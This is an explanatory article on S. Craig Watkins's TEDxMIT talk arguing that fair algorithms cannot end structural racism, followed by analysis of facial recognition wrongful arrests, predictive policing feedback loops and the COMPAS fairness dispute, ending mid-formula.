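# S. Craig Watkins's TEDx talk on why fixing biased algorithms will not end systemic inequality

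## The talk, its argument and its reception

S. Craig Watkins, a social scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, argues that technical work on "fair" algorithms will do little to end racial inequality. In his view, developers who try to make a model fair tend to think of racism as one person's prejudice against another, so they miss how inequality carries over between housing, schools, employers, lenders, hospitals and the police. He made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Racial Justice*, a talk at TEDxMIT in December 2021. Local organisers run TEDx events independently, using the format of the TED conference.

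Watkins was one of ten speakers at the fourth TEDxMIT, held at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The laboratory's director, Daniela Rus, gave the event's theme as "the good and bad of computing", according to MIT News' *The promise and pitfalls of artificial intelligence explored at TEDxMIT event*. Watkins was spending the academic year at MIT as a Martin Luther King Jr. Visiting Professor, where he joined research teams on policing and housing. At the University of Texas, he directed the racial justice strand of Good Systems, a university programme on ethical AI, according to MIT MLK Scholars' *S. Craig Watkins*.

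### From fair models to linked institutions

The talk begins with the spread of AI into policing, employment, health and lending, where a biased output can deprive someone of a job, a loan or their liberty. Models in these fields learn from records of past decisions. If a lender or police force treated Black people worse in the past, its records reflect that, and a model trained on them will tend to repeat the pattern in far more cases than one official could handle. "New systems can replicate historical biases at scale," Watkins said in *How artificial intelligence can help combat systemic racism*, a March 2022 MIT News profile.

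Developers responded to this criticism with technical definitions of fairness, which set rules about what may go into a model or conditions that its results must meet. Watkins described this response at length in April 2024 on Unlocking Us, the podcast of the researcher and author Brené Brown. Some developers build race-unaware models, which exclude race as an input, while others build race-aware ones, which use race or adjust their results by it. Watkins thinks the intentions are good, but he objects that the people who write the definitions have not asked, in the words of the talk's summary, "what constitutes fairness in the context of structural racism?"

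That question depends on a distinction Watkins drew in the talk between three kinds of racism. Suppose a Black family wants to buy a home, and an estate agent who dislikes Black people insults them or hides the better listings. This is interpersonal racism, which is prejudice or abuse by one person against another. Watkins's own examples were shouting slurs and harming individuals, according to Biometric Update's *Taking bias out of AI is starting to look like a job*. Now suppose that the agent and the bank's staff are courteous and feel no hostility, but the bank has a rule against very small mortgages, and most houses in the city's Black neighbourhoods are cheap enough to fall under it. The family is then a victim of institutional racism, which is unequal treatment that comes from the rules and habits of one institution.

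Structural racism, which Watkins also calls systemic racism, is inequality that arises from the links between institutions. For example, a family that cannot buy a home elsewhere stays in a neighbourhood with a poor school, so the children are less likely to reach college, and without college they are less likely to get a well-paid job. Their lower earnings then count against them when they apply for credit. If the police patrol the neighbourhood heavily, a son is also more likely to get an arrest record, which an employer may find. Watkins himself described the first part of this chain in 2024, from neighbourhood to school to college to employment, and added that where people live also affects their health. According to Biometric Update, he spoke in the talk about links between health care and credit markets, and between access to education and the criminal justice system.

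He also showed the audience a map of all this. Brown told him that it looked like the London Underground and was so complicated she found it frightening. The comparison suits the argument, since the connections between the parts of the system matter as much as the parts themselves, and a dataset about mortgages or arrests describes only one part.

Correcting a model in a single domain can leave the underlying inequality in place. Suppose a bank lends to anyone above a certain income, and 60 of every 100 white applicants qualify but only 40 of every 100 Black applicants do. A model that applies this rule treats any two people with the same income alike, so an auditor would find no prejudice in it. It still rejects 60% of Black applicants and 40% of white applicants, because of differences in wages that stem from differences in schooling and housing. The bank could instead approve equal shares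 of both groups, which is another common definition of fairness. That would close the gap in approvals but not change the incomes or whatever produced them, so next year's applicants would arrive with the same income gap.

Watkins told Brown that such fairness models are likely to be "largely ineffective" in the long run because they rest on the assumption that bias is individual. This seems too quick, since the links that spread disadvantage should also spread improvements. If housing affects schooling and schooling affects pay, a better mortgage decision should help with both, because the family that gets the loan can move to a district with a better school. For single-domain corrections to be largely ineffective, either their benefits must fade quickly or other institutions must renew the disadvantage faster than one corrected model can reduce it. Both are plausible, but they depend on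 the size of the effects, which a map of connections doesn't show. The weaker conclusion, that a fair model in one domain cannot be enough, does follow from what Watkins said.

Watkins's argument does not depend on bad intent. He told Brown that he knew of no evidence that companies such as OpenAI, Google or Facebook set out to build discriminatory systems. Bias enters through ordinary work, when people define a problem, prepare data and choose a model's design. Brown replied that the lack of intent makes the harm no smaller, and Watkins agreed. He also questions how people in the field define the "alignment problem", roughly the problem of AI systems acting against the values of the society that uses them. A model trained on an institution's past decisions may closely reproduce that institution's past conduct, so calling the model misaligned wrongly suggests a technical error. The people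 with the power to define "aligned" may also have little experience of being harmed by such conduct.

### How far the claim goes

Watkins's argument does not make him an opponent of AI, and he was already working on AI and health before the talk. *Can AI Support Youth Mental Health* (UT News, 2020) described a project he ran with graduate students on what they called "values-driven AI", which looked at how software might help adolescents and young adults overcome the cost, stigma and lack of information that keep them from seeking care. In the 2022 MIT profile he described a platform that collects real-time data on people's activities to look for the contexts in which certain mental states emerge, so that care providers can offer better help. At MIT he also worked with a team that built models from records of police interventions to find patterns in how officers treat different populations.

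Watkins mainly criticizes models that make or guide decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, when their makers present a fairness correction as an answer to racism. He has fewer reservations about models used to study institutions, such as the MIT policing models, though he does not expect much from them on their own. "We won't get there with computation alone," he said in 2022. In his view, a model can inform policy, but people still have to make the policy, and that takes skill in advocacy as well as in statistics.

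Watkins had made a similar argument a month before the TEDx event. In the abstract of an MIT seminar, *Designing AI for Racial Equity*, Watkins (2021) called for systems that "intentionally seek to eliminate the impacts of structural racism", and described the task as both technical and social. The technical side included datasets, data governance and modelling. The social side included understanding how structural racism works in the particular field and involving the people with a stake in it. This programme is more hopeful than the phrase "largely ineffective" suggests. He evidently thought in 2021 that designers could build systems to address structural inequality, provided they understood it.

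By 2024 he sounded less sure. He told Brown that he had no solution to offer and was not yet convinced computation could handle the full complexity of the links. The MIT teams had begun by modelling single domains, such as health care or housing discrimination, more precisely than earlier work had. Connecting the domains was much harder, and Watkins was not certain that researchers yet knew the right questions to ask or what data they would need. Housing and police records, for example, would have to cover the same people for long enough to trace the effect of a childhood address on adult wages. Researchers would then have to separate that effect from the effects of everything else that went with the address. Watkins said that he was still learning, and he did not claim to have shown that the task is impossible.

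### The remedies, and a project on youth suicide

Watkins's main remedy is to involve more kinds of people in designing AI. Computer scientists and engineers once handled these problems more or less alone, which he considers no longer defensible. He wants them to work with social scientists, ethicists, designers, experts in the field where the system will be used, and people from the communities it will affect. He calls this building AI "with rather than for" them.

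The example he gave Brown was a project on suicide among young Black Americans, for which the US National Institutes of Health awarded $998,739. Ying Ding, a professor at Texas, leads the project with colleagues including Watkins and researchers at Cornell's medical school, and its partners are two historically Black universities, Prairie View A&M and Tuskegee, according to UT Austin School of Information's *Use AI ML to Address the Crisis of Black Youth Suicide*. The team set out to identify social risks that precede suicide and find ways to build trust in AI among communities with reason to distrust it. Its advisory board includes behavioural health specialists and community members, among them Larry Wallace, co-founder of the Black Men's Health Clinic, according to Moody College of Communication's *UT Austin, Cornell researchers developing AI interventions to address suicide rates*. Watkins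 said the board could judge whether the team's dataset was suitable and whether a model's predictions were relevant to the problem as the community saw it. Research teams have more often built such models first and shown them to community groups afterwards.

The project uses the National Violent Death Reporting System, a US register that holds two reports on each death, one from a coroner or medical examiner and one from the police. Much of the important information in these reports is in ordinary prose, which Watkins described to Brown as a collection of stories. Three members of the project's team co-wrote a paper on how to extract facts from such prose, *A Multi-Stage Large Language Model Framework for Extracting Suicide-Related Social Determinants* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's method, a language model first picks out the sentences in a report that concern a given factor,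 such as eviction. A second model checks that each sentence is relevant, and a final step determines whether the event took place within two weeks before the death. The register's 2020 edition holds 267,804 suicides from 2003 to 2019, and the method covers eighteen factors, including job problems, school problems, loss of a home and trouble with the law.

Wang and colleagues reported that the staged method extracted these factors better than the models they compared it with, and that it helped people label reports faster and more accurately. The second result comes from a pilot in which six participants labelled a set of cases without help, then labelled the same cases a day later with the relevant sentences highlighted. Some of the improvement may therefore be due to having read the reports before.

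The work is relevant to the talk's argument because a single death report can mention a lost home, a lost job and a court case together, and few other datasets cover so many domains. However, the method codes each of these as an event in one person's last two weeks, so the results include evictions but not the reasons they are more common in some districts than in others. The records also cover suicides in general, not only those of young Black people, and police officers wrote half of the reports. Watkins wants the advisory board to raise questions like whether such accounts describe young Black people fairly.

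Watkins has turned the same concerns into questions for designers. His slides for a suicide prevention audience, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Behavioral Health Care* (Watkins, 2024), apply them to a chatbot for parents with postpartum depression. He asks whose problem the chatbot is solving, whether its data capture the systemic inequities in maternal health, which health outcomes the model should aim to improve, and what kinds of output would support parents equitably once it is in use. The chatbot was meant to recognise severe symptoms, pass those users on to emergency services with human staff, and show empathy without giving health care advice.

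Watkins proposes two further remedies in the 2022 profile, improving public understanding of AI and giving people rights over their data. For his mental health platform, those rights meant that users would have complete control over what they shared and what a care provider could see.

He also prefers the term "augmented intelligence", and told Brown that "artificial intelligence" might fall out of use within five or ten years. By "augmented" he means that a system should extend what people can do and leave them responsible for the result. He drew this lesson in the talk from the false arrests of two Black men after facial recognition errors. The 2024 slides include a plan from his own field to "automate the generation of personalized counseling advice" for people seeking mental health support on social media, and to compare it with traditional advice in a randomised trial. This looks closer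 to replacing a counsellor's work than to augmenting it, though the trial could show what is lost.

Watkins locates the trouble in the links between institutions, yet most of his remedies concern how people build and use AI systems. A community board can stop a team from training a model on bad data or solving the wrong problem, but it cannot change how a city funds its schools. Watkins would probably accept this, given his view that knowledge from models does not amount to change. Still, even AI built exactly as he advises would leave most of the work of reducing systemic inequality to housing policy, school finance and police reform.

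### Reception

The talk drew modest attention. Biometric Update, a trade publication on identification technology, covered it in January 2022 and understood it as a warning that removing racism from AI, and from society, would be a bigger fight than most commentators supposed. The article added that Watkins appeared to be arguing, paradoxically, that "only AI can make AI trustworthy, ethical or fair". This is partly right, since he uses models to study discrimination, but his stated position is that models should find patterns while people decide what fairness requires and change the institutions. The remark still applies if the links are too tangled for anyone to follow unaided, because reformers will then need models to see them, and those models will learn from the same flawed records.

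MIT included the talk in its online archive of Black history at the institute and embedded the recording in its profile of Watkins. Its news report on the event included a photograph of him but did not discuss what he said. The University of Texas listed the talk as further viewing for *Can We Trust AI to Make Big Decisions?*, a 2024 episode of the podcast *AI for the Rest of Us* with Watkins as the guest.

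Brown gave the warmest response. In April 2024 she told her listeners that the talk had changed how she thought about fairness, and she urged workplaces to show it over lunch and discuss it for forty minutes. She praised Watkins for making a difficult subject clear to people outside universities. Her endorsement is good evidence that the talk persuades a general audience, but she did not set out to test its claims.

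Nobody appears to have published a detailed rebuttal. The closest thing to a different view came from the MIT computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi, who gave the closing talk at the same event. She too said that models learn from human mistakes and that some groups of patients receive worse care than others. But she also said, "This is something we can fix," and according to MIT News she saw the main obstacle as a shortage of reliable data from diverse sources. Within medicine, she may well be right. Better data could make a diagnosis as accurate for Black patients as for white ones, which would be worthwhile in itself, but it would not change how many people fall ill because of where they live or how many can afford to see a doctor.

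## Wrongful arrests after facial recognition matches

In a 2024 interview with Brown, Watkins discussed the two false arrests from his TEDx talk without naming either man. One account fits Robert Williams, whom Detroit police arrested in January 2020. MIT News opened its profile of Watkins with the same arrest. The other man's identity is unclear from the interview.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

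In 2018 a thief took almost $4,000 worth of watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. A security camera recorded him, but the footage was grainy and a shadow fell across his face. Investigators used facial recognition software to compare an image from the footage with a database that included driver's licence photos. A search like this usually returns several people who look similar, and an examiner chooses one to pass on as a lead. In this case the lead was Williams's licence photo.

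The police had no eyewitness to confirm the match. They showed the footage to an employee of the store's insurance company, who picked Williams out of a set of photos, according to the Federation of American Scientists' 2026 report *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. This added almost no evidence, since the employee was comparing the same poor footage with the same man's face, as the software had done. The police did not check Williams's alibi. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which later sued on his behalf, alleges in *Williams v. City of Detroit* that the detective misled the magistrate by leaving facts out of his warrant application.

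Officers arrested Williams at his home in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for 30 hours, Metro Times reported. As Watkins told the story on Unlocking Us, Williams looked at the suspect's photo, said it obviously wasn't him and asked why he was there. The police replied that the computer must have got it wrong.

Watkins rejects that answer. He faults the people who acted on the match and attributes their mistake to automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine's output over their own evidence or judgement. He argues that the officers could see that the man in front of them was not the man in the photo, but deferred to the system's match anyway. Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, also blamed people, calling the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". Craig's explanation puts little blame on the software, whereas Watkins also considers the early systems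 faulty, with higher error rates for women and people with darker skin.

Accounts of these arrests often conflate three problems that need different remedies. The software may misidentify Black faces more often than white ones, a search may return a match even when the culprit is not in the database, and the police may arrest the person it names without looking for other evidence.

### How far the accuracy gap has narrowed

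Facial recognition software turns each face into a set of numbers and scores how similar any two faces are. If the score passes a cutoff, the software reports a match. A false positive is a match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two photos of the same person. False positives matter more for wrongful arrests because they lead the police to innocent people.

False matches also vary more between groups. Software trained on few Black faces may learn little about how to tell them apart, and so give two Black strangers a higher similarity score than two white strangers. If the cutoff for a match is the same for everyone, more of the Black pairs will pass it. *FRTE Demographics* reports that this can happen even with excellent photos. The page presents results from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that tests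 systems submitted by their makers.

In 2019 NIST published a large study of these differences. Democracy Now! reported its finding in June 2020 that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify people of colour than white people. That was the highest figure, and results varied widely between algorithms.

Overall accuracy has since improved. Between 2020 and 2025, the error rate in a NIST test that searches a large collection of mugshots fell by a factor of five. At a setting that allowed one false identification in about 300 searches, the best system missed a correct match about once in 2,000.

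The ratio between groups has not fallen as reliably. The Federation of American Scientists calculated from NIST's March 2025 data that the ten best systems produced, on average, about 23 times as many false positives for people born in West Africa as for people born in Eastern Europe. The false positive rate was also 4.6 times higher for women than for men. The best system's rate was about one in 50 for West African women over 65, compared with one in 15,000 for Eastern European men aged 35 to 50. Estimates for such narrow groups are noisy, and region of birth is only a rough proxy for race.

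Both trends can hold at once. Suppose an old system wrongly matches 100 of every million white pairs and 1,000 of every million Black pairs, and a new one wrongly matches 10 and 100. The gap has shrunk from 900 errors per million to 90, but a Black person is still ten times as likely to be wrongly matched. If police respond to the better software by running ten times as many searches, there will be as many errors as before.

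Some people dispute that the remaining gap is large. Brendan Klare, chief scientist at a face recognition company, told the federation's researchers that his firm sees a ratio of about 1.5 between racial groups, though he has an interest in the answer. *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man*, in the trade publication Biometric Update, described the differences for top-ranked algorithms as "very low". That fairly describes false negatives, but it does not fit the figures for false positives.

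Technical fixes can reduce the gap and are worthwhile, though some companies have made more use of them than others. Of eight companies whose systems the federation followed over several years, Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One Computing narrowed the differences by race, sex and age, while SenseTime's widened and the other four had mixed results.

These tests overstate the software's accuracy, however, because they use fairly good photos. One leading system missed a correct match about once in 500 attempts with mugshots, but about once in 30 with images from a kiosk. NIST's Patrick Grother showed in the slides for a June 2026 talk, *Face Recognition*, that very small images can also make strangers' faces score as alike. Nobody has a large collection of surveillance images with known identities, so the size of the racial gap in ordinary police work remains uncertain.

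### When the culprit is not in the database

Greater accuracy helps less with the second problem. Grother describes two ways to set up a search. In one, the software returns only faces that score above a cutoff, so it may return none. In the other, which suits detectives who want leads, it always returns a fixed number of candidates, such as the eight closest faces, however low their scores. If the culprit's photo is not in the database, all eight are innocent. Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in this case at 100%, and a better algorithm cannot lower it.

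A better algorithm may make the wrong candidates more convincing because it finds closer lookalikes. Police often put the chosen candidate's photo in a line-up with other people's photos, and a witness will naturally pick the person who most resembles the culprit. According to Yu and Wessler of the ACLU, at least seven wrongful arrests followed such line-ups.

A strict cutoff would prevent many of these false leads if officers did not lower it. In an example from Grother's slides, a search returns nobody with the cutoff at 45 and two leads with it at 42. Lowering the cutoff adds no new evidence, but a detective under pressure to solve a case has an obvious reason to do it.

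The makeup of the database also affects who is falsely matched. Suppose that software is equally likely to confuse two Black men or two white men, once in every 100,000 comparisons, and never confuses men of different races. The police search a database with mugshots of 600,000 Black men and 300,000 white men. When the culprit isn't in the database, they should expect six false matches if he is Black and three if he is white, because they have photographed twice as many Black men. This is the best support that facial recognition offers for Watkins's argument about structural racism, since the inequality comes from earlier arrests and would remain even if the algorithm had the same error rate for both races.

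### The checks that police skipped

By June 2026, the ACLU knew of 15 people whom US police had wrongly arrested after a false match, according to its *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026). The federation had counted at least nine in March. The true number is probably higher, because police do not always disclose using the software. The ACLU's list of places with known cases did not include Kentucky, where police arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 over a fraudulent cheque. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank.

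Police could easily have avoided many of these arrests. Yu and Wessler note that Michael Oliver, whom Detroit police arrested in 2019, had tattoos covering his arms, unlike the suspect. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking in 2023. In New Jersey, police arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

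Automation bias plausibly explains much of this, but not every case. In St Louis, police steered an assault victim towards identifying Christopher Gatlin, who then spent 17 months in jail. In another investigation, software could not produce a result from a poor surveillance image, so a detective who thought the suspect looked like the actor Woody Harrelson searched with a photo of Harrelson instead. He kept trying until he had a name, rather than deferring to the software.

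Watkins's appeal to common sense also has limits. He thought the officers should have noticed that the faces did not match, and in Robert Williams's case that seems right. But people are poor at comparing strangers' faces, especially those of another race, and modern software is usually better at it. Maryland detectives did compare the suspect's photo with that of Kimberlee Williams, a white grandmother in Oklahoma who had never been to Maryland, and thought the two looked similar. A second look at a face is therefore a weak safeguard, and the police needed to find out where she had been.

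Her case also shows how a doubtful match can seem more reliable as it passes between institutions. A bank investigator sent the suspect's image to an email list of police and private investigators, and someone on the list ran a search and replied with her name. The investigator told police in one county that the name came from facial recognition, but told police in two others only that someone had "recognized" her. She spent six months in jail and lost her job. Another innocent person, a North Carolina man arrested by the Jacksonville sheriff's office, lost his job, his home and custody of his children during three months in jail.

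Most of the known victims are Black, including all three in Detroit. This is consistent with higher false positive rates for Black people, but does not prove that those rates caused the arrests. Detroit is mostly Black, so even unbiased software would lead to mostly Black victims there. White people, including Robert Dillon in Florida and Angela Lipps in Tennessee, have also been wrongly arrested, which shows that careless policing can turn a false match into an arrest even without a racial gap in accuracy.

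### Detroit's rules and the case for a ban

Detroit agreed in June 2024 to pay Williams $300,000 and change its procedures, according to Insurance Journal's *Detroit to Pay $300K to Man Wrongfully Accused of Shoplifting* (2024). The city did not admit liability. The most important term in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) bars police from arresting someone, or asking for a warrant, based only on a facial recognition lead or on a lead plus a line-up. They must have other reliable evidence, and they need an independent reason even to hold the line-up.

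The attached police directive limits searches to serious violent crimes and home invasions, so officers could no longer run the search that led them to Williams. A second examiner and a supervisor must approve each lead. Any warrant request must include a report on the image's quality, with a warning that a result is always false if the suspect's photo is not in the database. The city also agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed facial recognition leads from February 2017 to August 2023, and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. The ACLU of Michigan said officers must receive training on the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

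The evidence rule is the most useful of these because, as long as the police obey it, it would protect an innocent person with an alibi whatever caused the false match, whether race, bad lighting or a missing photo. New York's police already treated matches as leads only, yet in 2025 they arrested Trevis Williams, who was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man the victim described. The police department in Florence, Kentucky, had a similar policy when its detective arrested Osorio, according to Osorio's lawsuit.

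Outside enforcement may make such rules harder to ignore. In November 2026 a federal judge allowed Osorio's suit to proceed and refused, at this stage, to give the detective immunity. He ruled that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", as quoted in ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Detectives who might have to pay damages themselves have a stronger reason to check an alibi. In Detroit, all three known wrongful arrests came before the settlement. That is encouraging but weak evidence, since such cases can take years to come to light. Kimberlee Williams was arrested in 2021, and the ACLU did not raise her case with the Maryland police until 2026.

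Police forces can point to successes with facial recognition. New York's made 2,878 arrests with its help in the first five years of use, and police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. In 2023 the FBI and a US missing children's centre identified or arrested 68 trafficking suspects, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which lists this among the technology's benefits. The 15 or 16 known wrongful arrests are few by comparison, but arrest counts don't measure how many of those people were guilty or how many cases detectives would have solved anyway. The case for the software is strongest where a mistake is easy to correct before it does harm, as when a parent can confirm a child's identity.

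More than 20 US cities and other jurisdictions, including San Francisco and Boston, have banned police from using facial recognition. A ban deals with all three problems, but it gives up the correct leads. Police may still receive a match by another route, such as the bank's email list in the Maryland case, and they can still arrest the wrong person on a mistaken witness's word. For serious crimes, Detroit's rules seem better than a ban where police can follow them. A force that cannot show it follows them has a much weaker case for keeping the software. Williams welcomed the new safeguards, but told reporters that "what we would like for them to do is not use it at all".

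## Predicting crime from police records

Police use predictive policing software to forecast where the next crime will happen or who will commit it, whereas they use facial recognition to look for a suspect after a crime. On Unlocking Us, Watkins said that a model meant to pick out repeat offenders can become one that "predicts who's most likely to be arrested".

An arrest depends on what the police do as well as on what the suspect did. Officers record offences that they see or somebody reports, and miss many others. Isaac (2018), in *Human in the Loop*, gives an example from New York, where police made 1,851 arrests for possessing marijuana in public in 1994 and 39,212 in 2003. Arrests rose because the police had changed their strategy, not because marijuana use had grown twentyfold, and the largest share took place in mostly Black and Latino neighbourhoods. A model trained on those records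 would have learned where officers were looking for marijuana.

### How a feedback loop works

Watkins described predictive policing as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Police expect crime in certain areas, patrol them heavily, make more arrests there and treat the arrests as a reason to keep patrolling. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions produce data that are then used to justify the same decisions.

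In a hypothetical example, people commit 100 offences a month in each of two areas, A and B. The police have ten patrols, and each records five offences a month wherever it goes. Out of habit, six patrols go to A and four to B, so the police record 30 offences in A and 20 in B. An analyst who sees only the records will conclude that A has 50% more crime.

If the police then divide their patrols in proportion to the records, A gets six again and B gets four, and the 60/40 split continues indefinitely. The gap widens if they send all ten patrols to the area with more records. A then gains 50 records in the second month and B gains none, bringing the totals to 80 and 20. After the third month they are 130 and 20, although the two areas still have the same amount of crime.

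The technical remedy for this error is to divide the first month's records by the number of patrols. Thirty divided by six is five, and so is 20 divided by four, which shows that the areas are alike. But this works only if a patrol notices the same share of offences in both areas. If officers in A search more people, or make arrests for things that their colleagues in B overlook, the records per patrol will differ even when the number of offences is the same. The correction also does nothing for people the police have already arrested in A, who will still have records when they apply for jobs.

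### Simulations with Oakland's drug records

In 2016 the statistician Kristian Lum and her colleague William Isaac tested whether real software could repeat this kind of bias. They used the published algorithm of PredPol, a company that sold crime forecasts to US police. The algorithm does not use race as an input. It divides a city into small squares, gives each a background crime rate, and raises the rate after every recorded crime. The increase fades with time, as in the earthquake aftershock models that inspired the algorithm.

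Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California. They chose drugs because health surveys estimate drug use independently of the police. The surveys suggested that drug users lived throughout the city, whereas the police records clustered in West Oakland and Fruitvale, two mostly non-white, low-income areas. Based on those records, the algorithm would have sent police to target Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, according to Isaac. In a second simulation, they assumed a 20% chance each day that officers would discover additional crime in a targeted square, and the algorithm gave increasingly high odds that most crime was in the squares it had already chosen.

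Mic's *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows* reported PredPol's objection that it didn't forecast drug crimes, because officers can enforce drug laws selectively. The company thereby conceded the main point about drug records, but its objection also limits what the Oakland result can show about PredPol's customers. Isaac replied that a company lobbyist had listed drug crime among its predictions when selling to San Francisco's police. Other critics pointed out that people don't always take drugs at home, where the surveys placed them. Lum answered them in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where she worked. She wrote that about 65% of the Oakland incidents concerned possession, and that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at social gatherings. She added that the loop in the second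 simulation didn't depend on the survey estimates.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues worked out mathematically why such loops occur. They imagined an urn of balls in two colours, one for each of two areas, with each ball standing for a recorded crime. Each day the police draw a ball, send their only officer to the matching area and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. When the areas have equal crime rates, the long-run share of each colour depends on the starting balls and on luck, so the police never learn that the rates are equal.

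A small real difference in crime makes the problem worse. Suppose the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to one area and 11% of visits to the other. The second area gains slightly more balls per visit on average, so the officer goes there more often, which adds still more balls. Ensign and colleagues proved that the officer eventually spends practically all of the time in the second area, although a split proportional to crime would be about 48/52. In a simulation based on the two Oakland areas with the most recorded drug crime, a split based on estimated drug use would have sent 56.7% of police to one area, but the model ended up sending 100% there. Adding crimes reported by residents reduced the error but did not remove it.

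Their remedy is to discard a share of the crimes officers find in each area, in proportion to how often they visit it. In the earlier example, police would drop 60% of the 30 records from A and 40% of the 20 records from B, leaving 12 in each. When Ensign and colleagues applied this rule to a simulation of PredPol, its forecasts moved to roughly the right proportions, though they remained noisy. Like dividing by patrols, the rule works only if officers discover crime at its true rate wherever they go, and Ensign and colleagues warned that it might fail otherwise.

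### The Los Angeles trial

These simulations may exaggerate the danger for burglary or car theft. Police usually learn about these crimes from victims, so extra patrols should add fewer records of them than of drug possession. Isaac cites a study of 26 large US cities in which a 10% increase in police officers per person was associated with only about a 1.5% increase in the rate at which people reported household thefts. This suggests a weak feedback loop.

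Reports have biases of their own, and they don't all point the same way. Isaac also cites survey evidence that non-white victims were less likely to report crimes, so forecasts based on reports could send too few patrols to their neighbourhoods. On the other hand, some people call the police about Black people who have done nothing criminal, as the lawyer Rashida Richardson pointed out in an interview featured in WHYY's *How does A.I. technology exacerbate inequalities in policing?*

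The best direct evidence comes from a randomised trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles police between November 2011 and January 2013. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) compared arrests on days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas with arrests on days when a human analyst chose them. Each day, officers received a map of 20 target squares, each 500 feet across, without knowing who or what had picked them. The forecasts covered burglary, car theft and theft from cars, and used only reported crimes.

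The racial mix of arrests across the divisions hardly changed. Among the Black, Latino and white people arrested, 41% were Black on both sets of days, and the small differences between groups could easily be due to chance (p = 0.70). Total arrests did not rise significantly in any division, but arrests inside the target squares nearly doubled on the algorithm's days.

| Division | Arrests in squares, analyst's days | Arrests in squares, algorithm's days | Black share, analyst's days | Black share, algorithm's days |
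|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Foothill | 33 | 61 | 6% | 15% |
| North Hollywood | 34 | 57 | 26% | 26% |
| Southwest | 102 | 208 | 70% | 76% |

*The algorithm's figures for North Hollywood are adjusted for its smaller number of days. Shares are of Black, Latino and white arrests.*

Brantingham and colleagues attribute the increase in arrests to better forecasts, since the algorithm's squares had two to three times as many reported crimes as the analyst's. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in Foothill, which is evidence against the fear that an algorithm makes officers arrest people more readily. The trial provides weaker evidence that the racial mix of arrests inside the squares stayed the same. The Black share rose in two of the three divisions, and although chance could easily explain this (p = 0.40), there were too few arrests in the squares to rule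 out a moderate effect. The division totals can't show whether the mix changed inside the squares, because the squares accounted for only 3% to 6% of all arrests.

The design also limits what the trial can show about feedback, because the police switched between the algorithm and the analyst from day to day, and any bias that built up in the records would have affected both. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the algorithm with an analyst could show that it was no worse than existing practice, but not that existing practice was fair. They had no data on stops and searches, and arrests made up only 1.6% of the force's contacts with the public. They also did not separate arrests by offence, so some of the extra arrests may have been for minor offences that officers noticed while watching for burglars. Two of the researchers, Brantingham and Mohler, had co-founded PredPol,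 which is a reason to want an independent replication.

Watkins's account of the loop therefore seems right for crimes that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession, and less certain for crimes that victims report. Brantingham and colleagues accept a similar distinction, writing that "pessimism may be warranted" if forecasts use arrests, discretionary crimes or personal information.

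### Predictive policing in 2025 and 2026

The Los Angeles police dropped PredPol in 2020, after their inspector general found too little data to show that it reduced crime, according to the R Street Institute, a US think tank. A randomised trial of another model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful fall in property crime. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, by PredPol, by then called Geolitica, with reported crimes. Only 0.6% of the robbery and assault forecasts and 0.1% of the burglary forecasts were correct. Patrols that deterred burglars could in principle make a good forecast look wrong, but a Plainfield captain said he didn't believe his department had used the software much, "if at all".

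These failures have not ended the practice. According to Spitler's *Fighting Pre-Crime?* (2026), the data company Palantir has sold police its Gotham platform with assurances that it can pinpoint likely crime locations. In September 2026, Techdirt's *Predictive policing* page covered a 404 Media investigation into US Border Patrol units that analyse Americans' financial activity and pass the results to local police, who stop drivers they do not suspect of any specific crime. American courts may do little to restrain such methods. Police need only "reasonable suspicion" to stop someone, and the legal scholar Elizabeth Joh argued in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025) that algorithmic predictions would probably count towards this flexible standard, as tips and observations do.

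Britain is expanding its use of predictive policing. In February 2025 Amnesty International counted at least 33 UK police forces that had deployed predictive tools, Computer Weekly reported. Of these, 32 had used them to make predictions about places and 11 about people. The government has put £4 million towards a crime map of England and Wales that it wants in service by 2030, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office explores policing with AI*. West Yorkshire Police use a tool that scores how likely a person is to reoffend, yet no specific law governs police use of AI in England and Wales, according to Statewatch's *England and Wales*. A wrong score may do more harm than a wrong forecast about a place, because it can affect the same person in several cases.

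### COMPAS and the choice between fairness measures

The best-known dispute over such scores concerns COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of reoffending from one to ten. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica analysed its use in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, Black people were nearly twice as likely as white people to have received a high-risk rating. The tool's maker, Northpointe, answered that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both races. Both were right about the numbers, and Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why:

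FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

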